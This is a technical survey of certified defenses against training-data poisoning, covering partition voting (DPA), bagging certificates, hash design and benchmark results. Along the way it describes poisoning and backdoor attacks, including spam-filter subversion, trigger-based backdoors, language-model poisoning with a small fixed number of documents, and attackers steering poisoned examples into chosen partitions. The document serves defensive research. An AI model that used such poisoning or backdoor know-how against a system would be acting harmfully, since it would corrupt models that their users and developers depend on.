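# Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning by Partitioning, Bagging and Voting

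## The poisoning threat and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning means tampering with a machine learning model's training data to change its later predictions. Attackers can often contribute training data as easily as honest users, because developers train spam filters on mail from strangers, recommender systems on ratings from anonymous accounts, and language models on text that almost anyone could have posted on the web. Since about 2020, one family of defenses has used proofs to address this threat. The defender divides the training set into many parts, or draws many small samples from it, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. A corrupted example reaches only a few of the models, so the margin of the vote gives a number of examples that an attacker could corrupt without changing the result. A certificate is a proof of this kind for one prediction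 and a stated attack size. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as wanted mail and spam.

Spam filtering also provided an early demonstration of the attack. SpamBayes learns from mail its users have received, scoring each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in wanted mail. If an attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary words and the filter trains on them as spam, it learns to treat those words as evidence of spam and starts filtering out legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of the training messages. They also built a focused attack that stopped victims from receiving specific emails. The focused attack is harder to notice because it may block an important message while barely changing the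 filter's overall error rate.

### What the attacker may do

A proof needs a precise statement of the attacker's powers, called a threat model. In the general model for poisoning, the attacker may insert new examples, remove existing ones or alter them in any way, including their labels, up to some total number of changes. The poisoned examples may be gibberish or look innocent, and the attacker may know both the clean data and the learning algorithm. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes the same knowledge, because a defense should not depend on secrecy, but it limits the attacker to adding points. This is arguably the ordinary case, because systems constantly collect new reviews and user feedback, whereas changing stored records would require breaking into the system.

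A narrower threat model lets the attacker change only the labels. It fits a developer who trusts the images in a dataset but has doubts about the people who labelled them. The restriction helps the defender considerably because, as Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, every voting model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models.

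An attacker's budget can be stated as a share of the training set or as a number of examples. Steinhardt and colleagues use a share, while certificates based on voting use a number. Recent evidence on language models suggests that a number better describes what an attack requires. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of malicious documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant across that range. If attacks needed a fixed share of the data, the largest dataset would have required about forty times as many as the smallest.

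### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one input

Most defenses against poisoning are empirical, meaning their designers have shown that they work against known attacks. A common type, data sanitization, deletes training points that look like outliers, but an attacker who knows the rule can design points that pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) did this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* and found that a small fraction of poisoned data was often enough to defeat the defenses. Steinhardt and colleagues had already pointed out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so success against known attacks proves little about new ones.

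Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average damage. The defender first discards every training point outside some permitted region, for instance any point too far from the centre of its class, and then fits a classifier to the rest. To bound the worst loss on future data, they replace it with the loss on the clean training data, and then bound that by the loss on clean and poisoned data together, since no point contributes a negative loss. This leaves a game in which the attacker chooses points that will survive the filter and the learner chooses the parameters that best fit all the data. An algorithm that alternates between finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to it produces an upper limit on the loss and a concrete attack that often comes close to that limit.

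The results depended heavily on the dataset. When the task was telling handwritten 1s from 7s and the filter used the true centre of each class, the certified upper bound on test error was 7%, even if the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, 3% of poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Using the true centres is an idealization. When the defender had to estimate them from the poisoned data, an attacker with the 30% budget raised the error on the digits to 40%.

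This bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for training loss to track test loss, and that the filter does not remove clean points that matter. Even when both assumptions hold, the bound limits only the average error, so individual inputs can still be misclassified. A 7% ceiling allows about 150 errors among the 2,163 test images of 1s and 7s, without restricting which images those are. It would therefore offer little protection against the focused attack on SpamBayes.

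A pointwise certificate instead applies to a single input. Suppose a learning method, trained on a dataset D, assigns the input x to class c. A certificate of size r proves that the method would still assign x to c after training on any dataset within r changes of D. The largest r for which the proof holds is the certified radius of that prediction. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. It also covers the case where D is already poisoned, which matters because whoever deploys a model seldom knows whether the training data are clean. If the prediction on the data as received has radius r, and the attacker made at most r changes, then the clean original is within r changes of the received data, so training on it would give the same prediction.

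A certificate guarantees that poisoning within a given radius would not change a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, says of a certified prediction that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". He is thinking of decisions such as loans and parole, where someone might tamper with the data to get a particular outcome. The certificate rules that out within this radius, but it does not help an applicant whom the clean model would have refused by mistake.

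The certificate also applies only to a fixed input x. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and then adds a trigger to the test input, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. A certificate for the original input does not cover the altered one, though some later schemes handle this case by splitting up the test input as well as the training data.

### A vote among seven models

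In a defense with seven base models (the models that vote), each model trains on its own seventh of the data. Suppose five classify an incoming email as wanted and two as spam. The vote margin, meaning the winner's votes minus those of its nearest rival, is three. If an attacker inserts one training example, it affects only one of the seven parts, and the other six models are unchanged, provided the training procedure is repeatable. At worst, the affected model switches from wanted to spam. The winner loses a vote and its rival gains one, so the margin falls by two, and the email is still classified as wanted by four votes to three. A second poisoned example in a different part could reverse the result, so the certified radius of this prediction is one.

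The argument holds for any poisoned example. It assumes that the attacker controls the affected model's vote, which often overstates the damage, since the example may well go to a model that already votes for spam, or may not change any vote. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, later obtained larger radii by assuming less damage at this step. The exact theorem for the simple vote also accounts for ties, which cannot occur with seven voters and two classes.

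A unanimous vote among seven models has a radius of three, the largest possible with seven voters. Larger radii need more voters, but with a fixed training set each model then gets less data, which makes the models worse and the votes closer. Nearly every design decision in this field is an attempt to get around this tradeoff.

Voting among models was first used to improve accuracy. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, drew repeated random samples from a training set, each as large as the set itself and with replacement, trained a predictor on each sample and took the most popular answer. The method helps with unstable learners, which change a lot when the data change a little. On one simulated benchmark it cut the error of classification trees from 29.1% to 19.3%. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification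 tasks*, argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, whose influence bagging was thought to reduce, and tested it on a spam filter and a web intrusion detector. They called the results preliminary but very promising and offered no proof. Breiman's version could hardly have supported a useful certificate, because any given example reaches about 63% of the models, more than enough to swing a vote. Certificates became practical when each model was trained on only a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi did this in 2020 with disjoint parts, and Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, did it concurrently with small random samples.

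### Two ways of counting an attack

These two papers count poisoned examples differently, which makes their published radii awkward to compare. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned datasets, which is the number of insertions and removals needed to turn one into the other. Altering an example or flipping its label takes one removal and one insertion, so it counts as two, though their separate label-flip defense counts each flip as one. Jia and colleagues subtract the number of examples the two datasets share from the size of the larger one, so an alteration counts as one.

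If an attacker removes *a* examples and inserts *b*, the symmetric difference is *a* + *b*, while Jia and colleagues' bagging count is the larger of *a* and *b*. The two are equal for pure insertion or pure removal, but for alterations, where *a* equals *b*, the symmetric difference is twice as large. A radius of *r* on the bagging count therefore also holds for any symmetric difference up to *r*, whereas a radius of *r* in symmetric difference guarantees protection against only half as many alterations. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, Levine and Feizi certify at least half of the test images against 509 insertions or removals, or 254 alterations.

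The difference can decide which method looks better. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, another standard benchmark, Wang and colleagues report that deep partition aggregation, Levine and Feizi's method, certifies more than 46% of test images correctly against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20. The figures for bagging and a close relative are below 40% and below 25%, and those certificates carry a 0.1% chance of error. If the attacker only inserts examples, the comparison is fair and deep partition aggregation clearly does better. Wang and colleagues defend the comparison on the ground that insertion is supposedly the most practical threat. But if the attacker alters 10 images, the relevant guarantee for deep partition aggregation is the one against 20, about 34%, while the one for bagging is still the one against 10, somewhere below 40%. Deep partition aggregation then no longer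 has a clear lead.

### How papers report robustness

A small test set is enough to define the usual measures. The table shows five emails that the seven models have voted on, with the certified radius that follows from each vote.

| Email | Votes for the predicted class | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 7 | correct | 3 |
| B | 6 of 7 | correct | 2 |
| C | 5 of 7 | correct | 1 |
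| D | 4 of 7 | correct | 0 |
| E | 6 of 7 | wrong | 2 |

Clean accuracy is the accuracy without poisoning, here four of five inputs, or 80%. Certified accuracy at r is the share of inputs that the vote classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. It is 60% at one poisoned example (A, B and C), 40% at two and 20% at three. Email E has a fairly large radius but doesn't count toward any of these figures, because its certificate covers a wrong prediction. The median certified radius is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. With so few inputs, certified accuracy skips 50%, dropping from 60% to 40%, so the convention is to take the largest attack size at which at least half of the test set is still correct and certified, which here is one.

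Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy after an attack of a given size. On the task of separating 1s from 7s, an undefended neural network did worse than random guessing once an attacker had flipped 4% of the training labels, while Rosenfeld's defense against label flips kept a certified accuracy of 75%. The true accuracy under attack may be much higher than the bound, because the calculation assumes the attacker can choose all of its poisoned examples anew for each test input. For instance, an attacker with two poisoned examples may use one pair to change the prediction for email C and a different pair for email D. A real attacker has to poison the training set once for all inputs, and collective certificates use that fact to raise the bound.

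## Deep partition aggregation: one vote per partition

Levine and Feizi presented deep partition aggregation (DPA) at the ICLR conference in 2021. They adapted it from their earlier defense against changes to a few pixels of a test image. That defense classified many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels blanked out at random, and took the most common answer. DPA instead hides most of the training set from each classifier that votes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that partitioning and voting still give the best certificates for image classifiers. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), voting over partitions or random samples is the most popular way to get provable robustness against poisoning.

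### The algorithm

Before training, the defender fixes the number of partitions k, a training procedure and a hash function. The hash function turns any example into a whole number, and always into the same number for the same example. The rest takes four steps:

1. Compute the hash of each training example, divide it by k and keep the remainder, which is the number of the example's partition.
2. Train one base model on each partition, using nothing from the others.
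3. Run all k models on a new input and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower number in a fixed list of classes.

For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 27,431 goes to partition 31, because dividing 27,431 by 50 leaves a remainder of 31. The winning class needs only a plurality, so 20 votes out of 50 are enough if no other class has as many. The base model can be any classifier, including a deep neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's internal workings. Rosenfeld's defense against label flips covered only linear classifiers.

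### What the hash may depend on

The partition number an example receives must depend on that example and on nothing else an attacker could have changed. Many natural ways of splitting a dataset break this rule. For example, a defender might assign examples in file order, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2, and so on. An attacker who inserts one example at the top of the file then shifts every later example to the next partition. All the models now train on different data, so one insertion could in principle change every vote, and no prediction has a certificate.

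Setting k based on dataset size causes the same trouble. If a defender wants about 1,000 examples per partition, they might set k to the training set size divided by 1,000, rounded up. With 50,000 examples, k is 50. Adding one example raises k to 51, and nearly every example changes partition because dividing by 51 leaves different remainders. The defender therefore has to choose k in a way that the attacker's insertions can't influence.

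Splitting by position can work against an attacker who cannot reorder the examples. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, begin with a learner that relies on this assumption, then drop it by hashing each example individually. Gosch and colleagues state the rule more generally: the hash may use any data known to be clean, but an object's partition must not depend on any other object that may be poisoned. In their setting, an attacker changes a network's links but not the descriptions of its nodes, so they assign each link by hashing the descriptions of the two nodes it joins. They use MD5, an old general-purpose hash function.

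Data can also leak between partitions. Image classifiers usually rescale their inputs by the average and spread of the pixel values, and the published training recipe that Levine and Feizi started from computed those constants on the entire training set, even when it trained on a small part. One poisoned image would then have slightly changed the input to every model, so Levine and Feizi computed the constants separately for each partition. Tuning a learning rate on the pooled data would cause a similar leak. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026), which applies the scheme to software that writes programs from sample inputs and outputs, contains a similar case. If the software collected constants for its programs from all the samples, one corrupted sample could change the programs available to several partitions, and the certificate would fail.

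### The radius and its proof

Let *w* be the number of votes for the winning class and *v* the number for some rival. Let *t* be 1 if the rival comes earlier in the list of classes, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Against that rival, the prediction is safe from any attack of up to

r = ⌊(*w* − *v* − *t*) / 2⌋

insertions and removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. The certified radius is the smallest value of r over all rivals.

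The proof compares the models trained on the clean data with those trained on the poisoned data:

- An attack of r insertions and removals changes at most r partitions, because each example belongs to one partition whatever else the dataset contains.
- An unchanged partition produces the same model as before, and so the same vote. At most r votes can therefore differ.
- The winner loses at most r votes and the rival gains at most r, so the winner's lead is still at least *w* − *v* − 2r. By the choice of r, this is at least *t*.
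- If *t* is 0, the winner is level or ahead, and it wins ties. If *t* is 1, it is ahead by at least one vote. Either way the prediction stands.

If 50 models split their votes 30, 12 and 8 among three classes, the winner leads the runner-up by 18. Nine poisoned examples, each in a different partition and each turning a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, would tie the two at 21. Ties go to the class listed first, so the radius is 9 if the original winner is listed before the runner-up and 8 otherwise. The class with eight votes doesn't affect the radius, because it would need more poisoned examples to overtake the winner. The tie-break matters only when the lead is even. With a lead of 17, for example, the radius is 8 either way.

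A radius of 9 covers only four altered images, because each alteration counts as two changes, but it covers nine label flips. The pixel sum doesn't include the label, so an image with a flipped label stays in its partition and only one model changes.

### Making training repeatable

The second step of the proof requires deterministic training, in which the same partition always produces the same model. The certificate compares two training runs, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, but the defender performs only one. If each run used fresh random numbers, a model could change its vote without any poison in its partition.

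Neural network training normally involves randomness, including random starting weights, batches and image crops. Levine and Feizi fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates all of these. They also sort each partition by pixel values, then by label, before training, so that the original order of the examples has no effect. Wang and colleagues call the need for deterministic training "hardly an issue", because most, if not all, classification algorithms can be made deterministic.

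The seed may differ between partitions as long as the defender fixes the seeds in advance, and Levine and Feizi use the partition's number. Compared with giving every model the same seed, this gave higher clean accuracy in all seven comparisons they ran with DPA, though always by less than one percentage point. The largest gain was on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German road signs, where accuracy with 100 partitions rose from 54.98% to 55.90%. The median certified radius changed little, rising in some comparisons and falling in others.

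The likely reason is that models with the same seed make more of the same mistakes. Voting corrects errors that the models make separately but not errors they share. If the models were independent and each was right more than half the time, a large vote would almost always be right. Levine and Feizi found it somewhat surprising that the seed matters, since the models train on entirely different images. They suggest that a shared seed leads to the same cropping pattern for every model, which could give them all the same bias when each sees so little data.

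### An attacker who aims

The pixel sum is a crude hash, because making one pixel slightly brighter moves an image to the next partition. An attacker who knows k can therefore choose which model each poisoned image reaches. With a plain pixel sum, it looks right to assume that attackers can do this easily, although Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider that assumption a confusion. The attacker's control doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof already assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different partition and switches a vote from the winning class to the runner-up.

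An attack is more efficient in practice if the attacker can choose which model each poisoned image reaches. In the vote of 30, 12 and 8, an image that lands at random has a 60% chance of reaching a model that votes for the winner. Even if the image fully controls that model's vote, whichever model it reaches, it cuts the lead by 1.36 votes on average, compared with 2 for an image aimed at the right model. An attacker who couldn't aim would need about 13 images to close the lead of 18, and more once some landed in the same partition. A secret hash could provide this extra protection in practice by preventing aiming, but the certified radius would still be 8 or 9.

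Wang and Feizi propose a hash that is harder to manipulate. It multiplies each pixel value by its own random weight and takes the sum modulo a large prime. They used two sets of weights and a prime just above 2^48, which left a chance of roughly 1 in 10^17 that any two of their 1,281,167 training images would share a hash. Since no two images collided, they could also sort the data by hash value, which is faster than comparing images pixel by pixel. The weights would have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could work out which pixel to change to manipulate the hash.

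Any hash of this kind also produces partitions of unequal size. With 60,000 digits in 3,000 partitions, the average partition has 20 images, but some have far fewer. The imbalance lowers accuracy because a learner usually loses more from having ten images too few than it gains from having ten extra. Levine and Feizi measured the effect in their label-flip defense, where the images are trustworthy and the defender can sort them and deal them out evenly. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, equal partition sizes raised the median certified radius from 606 label flips to 645. On CIFAR-10 and the road signs, the difference was minimal. DPA can't use the sorted order because an inserted image would shift the position of every image after it.

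Identical examples have identical hashes, so duplicates all go to the same partition and can make the partitions more uneven. This helps the defender in one way, because a spammer who sends the same message a thousand times affects only one model. Gao and colleagues instead hash each example together with the number of identical copies before it, which spreads the copies over the partitions. They also train models only on partitions with enough examples.

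### Results on three image datasets

Levine and Feizi tested DPA with a small convolutional network as the base model. The table gives the results for the k with the largest median certified radius on each dataset. The attack sizes count insertions and removals.

| Dataset | Training images | k | Images per partition (average) | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
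|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |

On MNIST, the vote is right 93% of the time, even though a typical base model gets about half the digits wrong. The wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the right answer can lead by a wide margin without a majority. If the right digit got 49.54% of the votes on every image and the rest split evenly, the lead would be about 1,300 votes and the radius about 650. The actual median radius is lower, presumably because wrong votes tend to go to a digit that looks similar.

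CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST. With a thousand photographs per model, accuracy is only 56%, and the median radius of 9 is 0.018% of the training set, compared with 0.85% for MNIST. When Wang and colleagues reran the 50-partition version, certified accuracy fell from 63.15% at 3 insertions or removals to 19.36% at 20. With 250 partitions, their certified accuracy at 20 was about 34%.

The result on road signs was better than on CIFAR-10, although the road-sign dataset has fewer training images and 43 classes. Levine and Feizi then evened out the lighting in each photograph before training (histogram equalization). With 50 partitions, this raised the median radius from 20 to 23 and the clean accuracy from 89.20% to 91.84%. Each image is processed separately, so no information passes between partitions.

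All of these medians may be one too high. For the label-flip defense with 50 partitions, Levine and Feizi list a median of 25 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Under their theorem, only predictions of the first class in the list can have a radius of 25, and a unanimous vote for any other class has a radius of 24. Each published median may therefore be the smallest attack size at which fewer than half the images are certified, rather than the largest at which at least half are. Subtracting one would barely change the median of 509 but would lower the CIFAR-10 median from 9 to 8.

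### The ceiling and the cost

With k models, the certified radius cannot exceed k/2. Better base models can only bring predictions closer to that limit. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues on road signs with 50 partitions, certified accuracy was 64.14% at 15 insertions or removals but only 14.27% at 24, where a prediction needs at least 49 of the 50 votes. At 26 it must be zero, because the limit for 50 models is 25.

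Raising the maximum certified radius requires more partitions, and some datasets are too small to fill them. Gosch and colleagues give an extreme case from Cora-ML, a citation network of scientific papers where each paper must be assigned to one of seven topics. If 40% of the papers have labels and the defender divides them among 281 partitions, each model gets about four labelled papers, fewer than the number of topics. Even then, the radius cannot exceed 140 label flips. With only 80 partitions, accuracy had already fallen close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single model trained on all the data.

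Each example goes to only one model, so training all k models processes no more data than training a single model for the same number of passes. The models can also train in parallel. The 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about an hour and a quarter of computing on one graphics processor. Fixed overheads add up when the partitions are tiny, and the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours, or 0.27 minutes each.

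Prediction takes more computation, since every input must go through all k models. Wang and Feizi reduced this computation by shrinking the base models. The computation in most neural networks grows with the square of the width of their layers, so dividing the width by the square root of k should keep the total roughly constant. They tested this on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Sixteen narrow models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model. Classifying 50,000 images took 77.9 seconds instead of 13.6, which is nearly six times as long but well short of sixteen times. Part of the extra time comes from the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes and shrinks only in proportion to the width. The sixteen models chose the right class for 18.29% of the images, compared with 52.53% for the single model, and no prediction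 could have a certified radius above 8.

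## Bagging: certificates from random subsamples

In deep partition aggregation (DPA), a hash function assigns each example to one model. Jia and colleagues instead train each base model on a subsample of m examples, drawn at random with replacement from the N training examples. This is Breiman's bagging, except that m is a small fraction of N rather than equal to N.

The certificate applies to an idealized vote. For a given input, the label probability of a class is the chance that a model trained on a random subsample predicts that class. The idealized ensemble returns the class with the highest label probability. With 60,000 training images and m = 100 there are roughly 10^478 possible subsamples, so the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a thousand or so trained models. Unlike in DPA, training itself may be random, because the label probability averages over that randomness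 too.

### How much poison the vote can absorb

Suppose an attacker alters r of the N training examples. A subsample that contains none of them gives the same model as before. Each draw misses the altered examples with probability 1 − r/N, so the chance that a subsample contains at least one is

q = 1 − (1 − r/N)^m.

At worst, every one of those subsamples used to produce a vote for the winning class and now produces a vote for the runner-up. Write p₁ and p₂ for the label probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. The winner falls to p₁ − q and the runner-up rises to p₂ + q, so the prediction is safe as long as q is less than half the gap between p₁ and p₂. Solving for r gives

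r < N · (1 − (1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2)^(1/m)),

and the certified radius is the largest whole number that satisfies this.

For N = 60,000, m = 100, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, half the gap between p₁ and p₂ is 0.425, so at least 57.5% of subsamples must stay clean. The hundredth root of 0.575 is about 0.99448. Subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 60,000 gives 331.1, so the radius is 331. With 331 altered images, 42.49% of subsamples contain poison. With 332, the share is 42.59%, just over the 42.5% limit.

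DPA with 600 partitions would also give each model about 100 images. With the same vote shares, the winner would lead by 510 votes, for a radius of about 255 insertions or removals, which covers 127 alterations. Part of bagging's advantage comes from collisions, where a subsample contains two or more altered images but only the first does damage. DPA's worst case has no collisions. The rest of the advantage arises because DPA counts each alteration as two changes.

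### The Neyman-Pearson argument

The same reasoning has to cover attackers who insert and remove examples, which changes the size of the dataset and therefore the probability of every subsample. Jia and colleagues handle this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions produced a sample. Here the two distributions are subsamples of the clean dataset and subsamples of the poisoned one. Every possible subsample belongs to one of three groups:

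- Subsamples with at least one example that the attacker removed or altered, in its original form. Only the clean dataset can produce these.
- Subsamples with at least one example that the attacker inserted, or the altered version of one. Only the poisoned dataset can produce these.
- Subsamples made up entirely of examples that the two datasets share. Either dataset can produce these.

The lemma identifies the worst learner consistent with the known label probabilities. That learner votes for the winner on every subsample in the first group, which disappears after the attack, and on enough shared subsamples to make up the rest of p₁. It votes for the runner-up on every subsample in the second group and on the shared subsamples that already gave the runner-up p₂. If the winner stays ahead with this learner, it stays ahead with any other learner consistent with those probabilities.

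The result is the paper's Theorem 1. If N′ is the size of the poisoned dataset, the prediction is safe against r poisoned examples when

(N′/N)^m − 2 · ((max(N, N′) − r)/N)^m + 1 < p₁ − p₂

for every N′ from N − r to N + r. The exact statement also subtracts two rounding terms from the gap, because every label probability is a multiple of 1/N^m when the learner is deterministic. Each term is smaller than 1/N^m, so neither matters in practice.

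Setting N′ = N gives back the rule for altered examples. Jia and colleagues show that this is the worst case for any r small enough to certify, because the left side is largest there. An attacker with a mixed strategy therefore gains nothing over one who only alters examples, and the simple closed form covers every attack. In their experiments, the curves for alterations and for all attacks coincide.

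An attacker who can only remove or only insert examples is weaker than one who can alter them. Removal creates no new subsamples that could vote for the runner-up, so q only has to stay below the whole gap, and the radius in the worked example rises from 331 to 1,127. Insertion raises it to 370, because inserted examples dilute all the clean subsamples equally, including those that already voted for the runner-up, whereas an attacker who alters examples can target those that produced the winner's votes.

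### Tight for a learner nobody would build

Jia and colleagues also prove that this radius is the largest that can be certified without assumptions about the learner. For any larger attack, there is some learner with the same label probabilities, and some poisoned dataset, for which the winner loses or ties. The theorem omits the rounding terms and requires that p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1 and that the other classes can share the remaining probability without any overtaking the runner-up. With ten classes, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05 meet both conditions.

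The proof constructs the bad learner, which in the worked example votes for the winner on every subsample that contains one of 332 particular images, and for the runner-up on every subsample that contains an altered version of one of them. After the attack, the winner drops from 90% to 47.41% and the runner-up rises from 5% to 47.59%.

No ordinary learner behaves like this. It would have to reverse its answer because of one image in a hundred, always in the attacker's favour, and its original votes would have to depend on exactly the images the attacker chose. The true radius for a real neural network is probably much larger, but the theorem proves that p₁ and p₂ alone are not enough to show it. Certificates are called black-box if they use only the base models' outputs and assume that one poisoned example can change a model's vote to any class.

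The outputs contain more information than these two probabilities. For each training example, Wang and colleagues look at how the models that trained on it voted. Their infinite aggregation applies this to random subsamples. It is an idealized scheme related to the finite aggregation described in the next section.

### Estimating the probabilities from a finite vote

The defender trains, say, 1,000 models on 1,000 random subsamples and counts their votes. If 900 vote for the winner, p₁ is probably near 0.90 but could be lower, so a proof can't assume it is 0.90. Jia and colleagues therefore replace p₁ with a lower bound and p₂ with an upper bound, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower bound on p₁ is the value at which a count of 900 or more would be very rare. The upper bound on a rival's probability is the value at which a count as low as the rival's would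 be very rare. They also cap the runner-up's bound at 1 minus the winner's lower bound, since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Each bound must have a very small chance of failing, because the same 1,000 models classify the whole test set. Jia and colleagues allow a total failure probability of 0.1%. Dividing it among 10,000 test images leaves 1 in 10 million for each image, and dividing again among ten classes leaves 1 in 100 million for each bound. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. This holds even if the failures are related, which matters here because one unlucky set of models could distort many predictions at once.

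Using confidence bounds instead of the raw vote shares reduces the certified radius more when the vote is split than when it is unanimous. If 900 models vote for the winner and 50 for the runner-up, the bounds are about 0.838 and 0.099, and the radius drops from 331 to roughly 275. If the vote is unanimous, the lower bound is 0.982 and the radius is 393, compared with 414 if the defender knew that p₁ was exactly 1.

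If the winner's lower bound isn't above the runner-up's upper bound, the procedure abstains, and certified accuracy counts the abstention as a miss. At this confidence level, it abstains on a two-way split of 580 votes to 420, whereas DPA with 1,000 partitions would return the winner with a radius of about 80. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can also sometimes turn an answer into an abstention. The certificate guarantees that the idealized vote on the poisoned data still has the same winner, but the attack may have shrunk the gap so much that a sample of 1,000 models is too small to confirm it.

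### Failure probability in a running service

A failure here means that the procedure reports too large a radius for some input, so an attack within that radius might succeed. The prediction may still be correct, and there may have been no attack.

The 0.1% covers a test set of fixed size. Wang and colleagues object that an online service keeps answering, so its total chance of error keeps growing. At 1 in 10 million per input, a service that certifies a million different inputs a day could expect up to one faulty radius every ten days. They are right, but planning for many more inputs can reduce the radius only slightly. Splitting the 0.1% among a billion inputs instead of 10,000 lowers the radius of a unanimous vote from 393 to 380, though closer votes lose more. A service with no planned end could allow each new input a smaller chance of error than the last, so that the total never passes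 0.1%. Later inputs would then get smaller radii unless the defender trained more models. DPA avoids the problem because it counts all its votes exactly.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker can't predict the random draws. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the subsamples are fixed and the attacker may choose examples accordingly. In that setting, both the sampling and the training must be reproducible, as in DPA. The defense can't certify anything once the attacker can alter enough examples to reach more than half of the models. Random sampling makes this easier for the attacker because some examples end up in far more subsamples than others.

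With 1,000 subsamples of 100 images from MNIST, the average image is in 1.7 of them, but about 100 images should be in seven or more. Together, those 100 would reach roughly half the models, so someone who knew the draws could overturn even a unanimous vote by altering about 100 images. The certificate gives a much larger number, 393, because it assumes fresh draws. A defender who relies on it should therefore draw the subsamples after the dataset is final, with a random seed that the attacker can't learn. Chen and colleagues' hash bagging, described in a later section, instead limits how many models any example can reach.

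### Results on MNIST and the choice of m

On MNIST, with m = 100 and 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certify correct predictions on 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned examples of any kind. DPA does about as well if the attacker only inserts or only removes examples. With 1,200 partitions, Wang and colleagues measured 92.11% at an attack size of 100. Altering 100 images counts as an attack of size 200 against DPA, which lowers its figure to 86.45%. The two experiments used different networks, so small differences don't mean much, but bagging looks better against alterations here.

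The subsample size m controls the same tradeoff as the partition size in DPA. A larger m raises clean accuracy, but certified accuracy drops faster as the attack grows. The table lists the values of m that Jia and colleagues tested and the largest radius the theorem could certify for each, assuming a unanimous vote and exact probabilities. The last column gives the limit for DPA with partitions of the same size, counted in insertions and removals.

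| Dataset | m | Largest possible radius, bagging | Largest possible radius, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 1,370 | 1,000 |
| MNIST | 50 | 826 | 600 |
| MNIST | 100 | 414 | 300 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 69 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 34 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 11 | 8 |

The bagging limit is about 39% higher than the partitioning limit throughout, because several poisoned examples can land in the same subsample. The choice of m is harder on CIFAR-10. Even 3,000 photographs are few for training a network to recognize ten kinds of object, and with m = 3,000 no prediction can have a radius above 11. Jia and colleagues got much better certified accuracy with only 100 photographs per model by starting from a network pretrained on other images, which they assumed to be clean.

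### Comparisons with other certified defenses

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with earlier certified defenses on the smaller task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, which has 13,007 training images. The earlier methods train every model on the entire training set, so they are too slow for larger tasks. With m = 50 and 1,000 models, bagging kept a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples, while the earlier methods had a certified accuracy of zero.

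One baseline, by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit each example's influence on the model. Its guarantee covers expected accuracy over the test set, not individual predictions. Jia and colleagues gave this baseline a small advantage by using its measured average accuracy without a margin for estimation error.

The other baseline extends Rosenfeld's label-flip defense to whole examples. It reduces each pixel to black or white, randomly flips 30% of the pixels and labels, and certifies robustness to a number of changed pixels and labels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and one label, so dividing that number by 785 gives the number of poisoned images the method can tolerate. Tolerating 50 would take a certificate against 39,250 changes. The zero is therefore not very informative about the method, which was designed for attackers who change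 a few features, but it does show how poorly such guarantees convert into protection against arbitrary examples. The differential privacy baseline did better.

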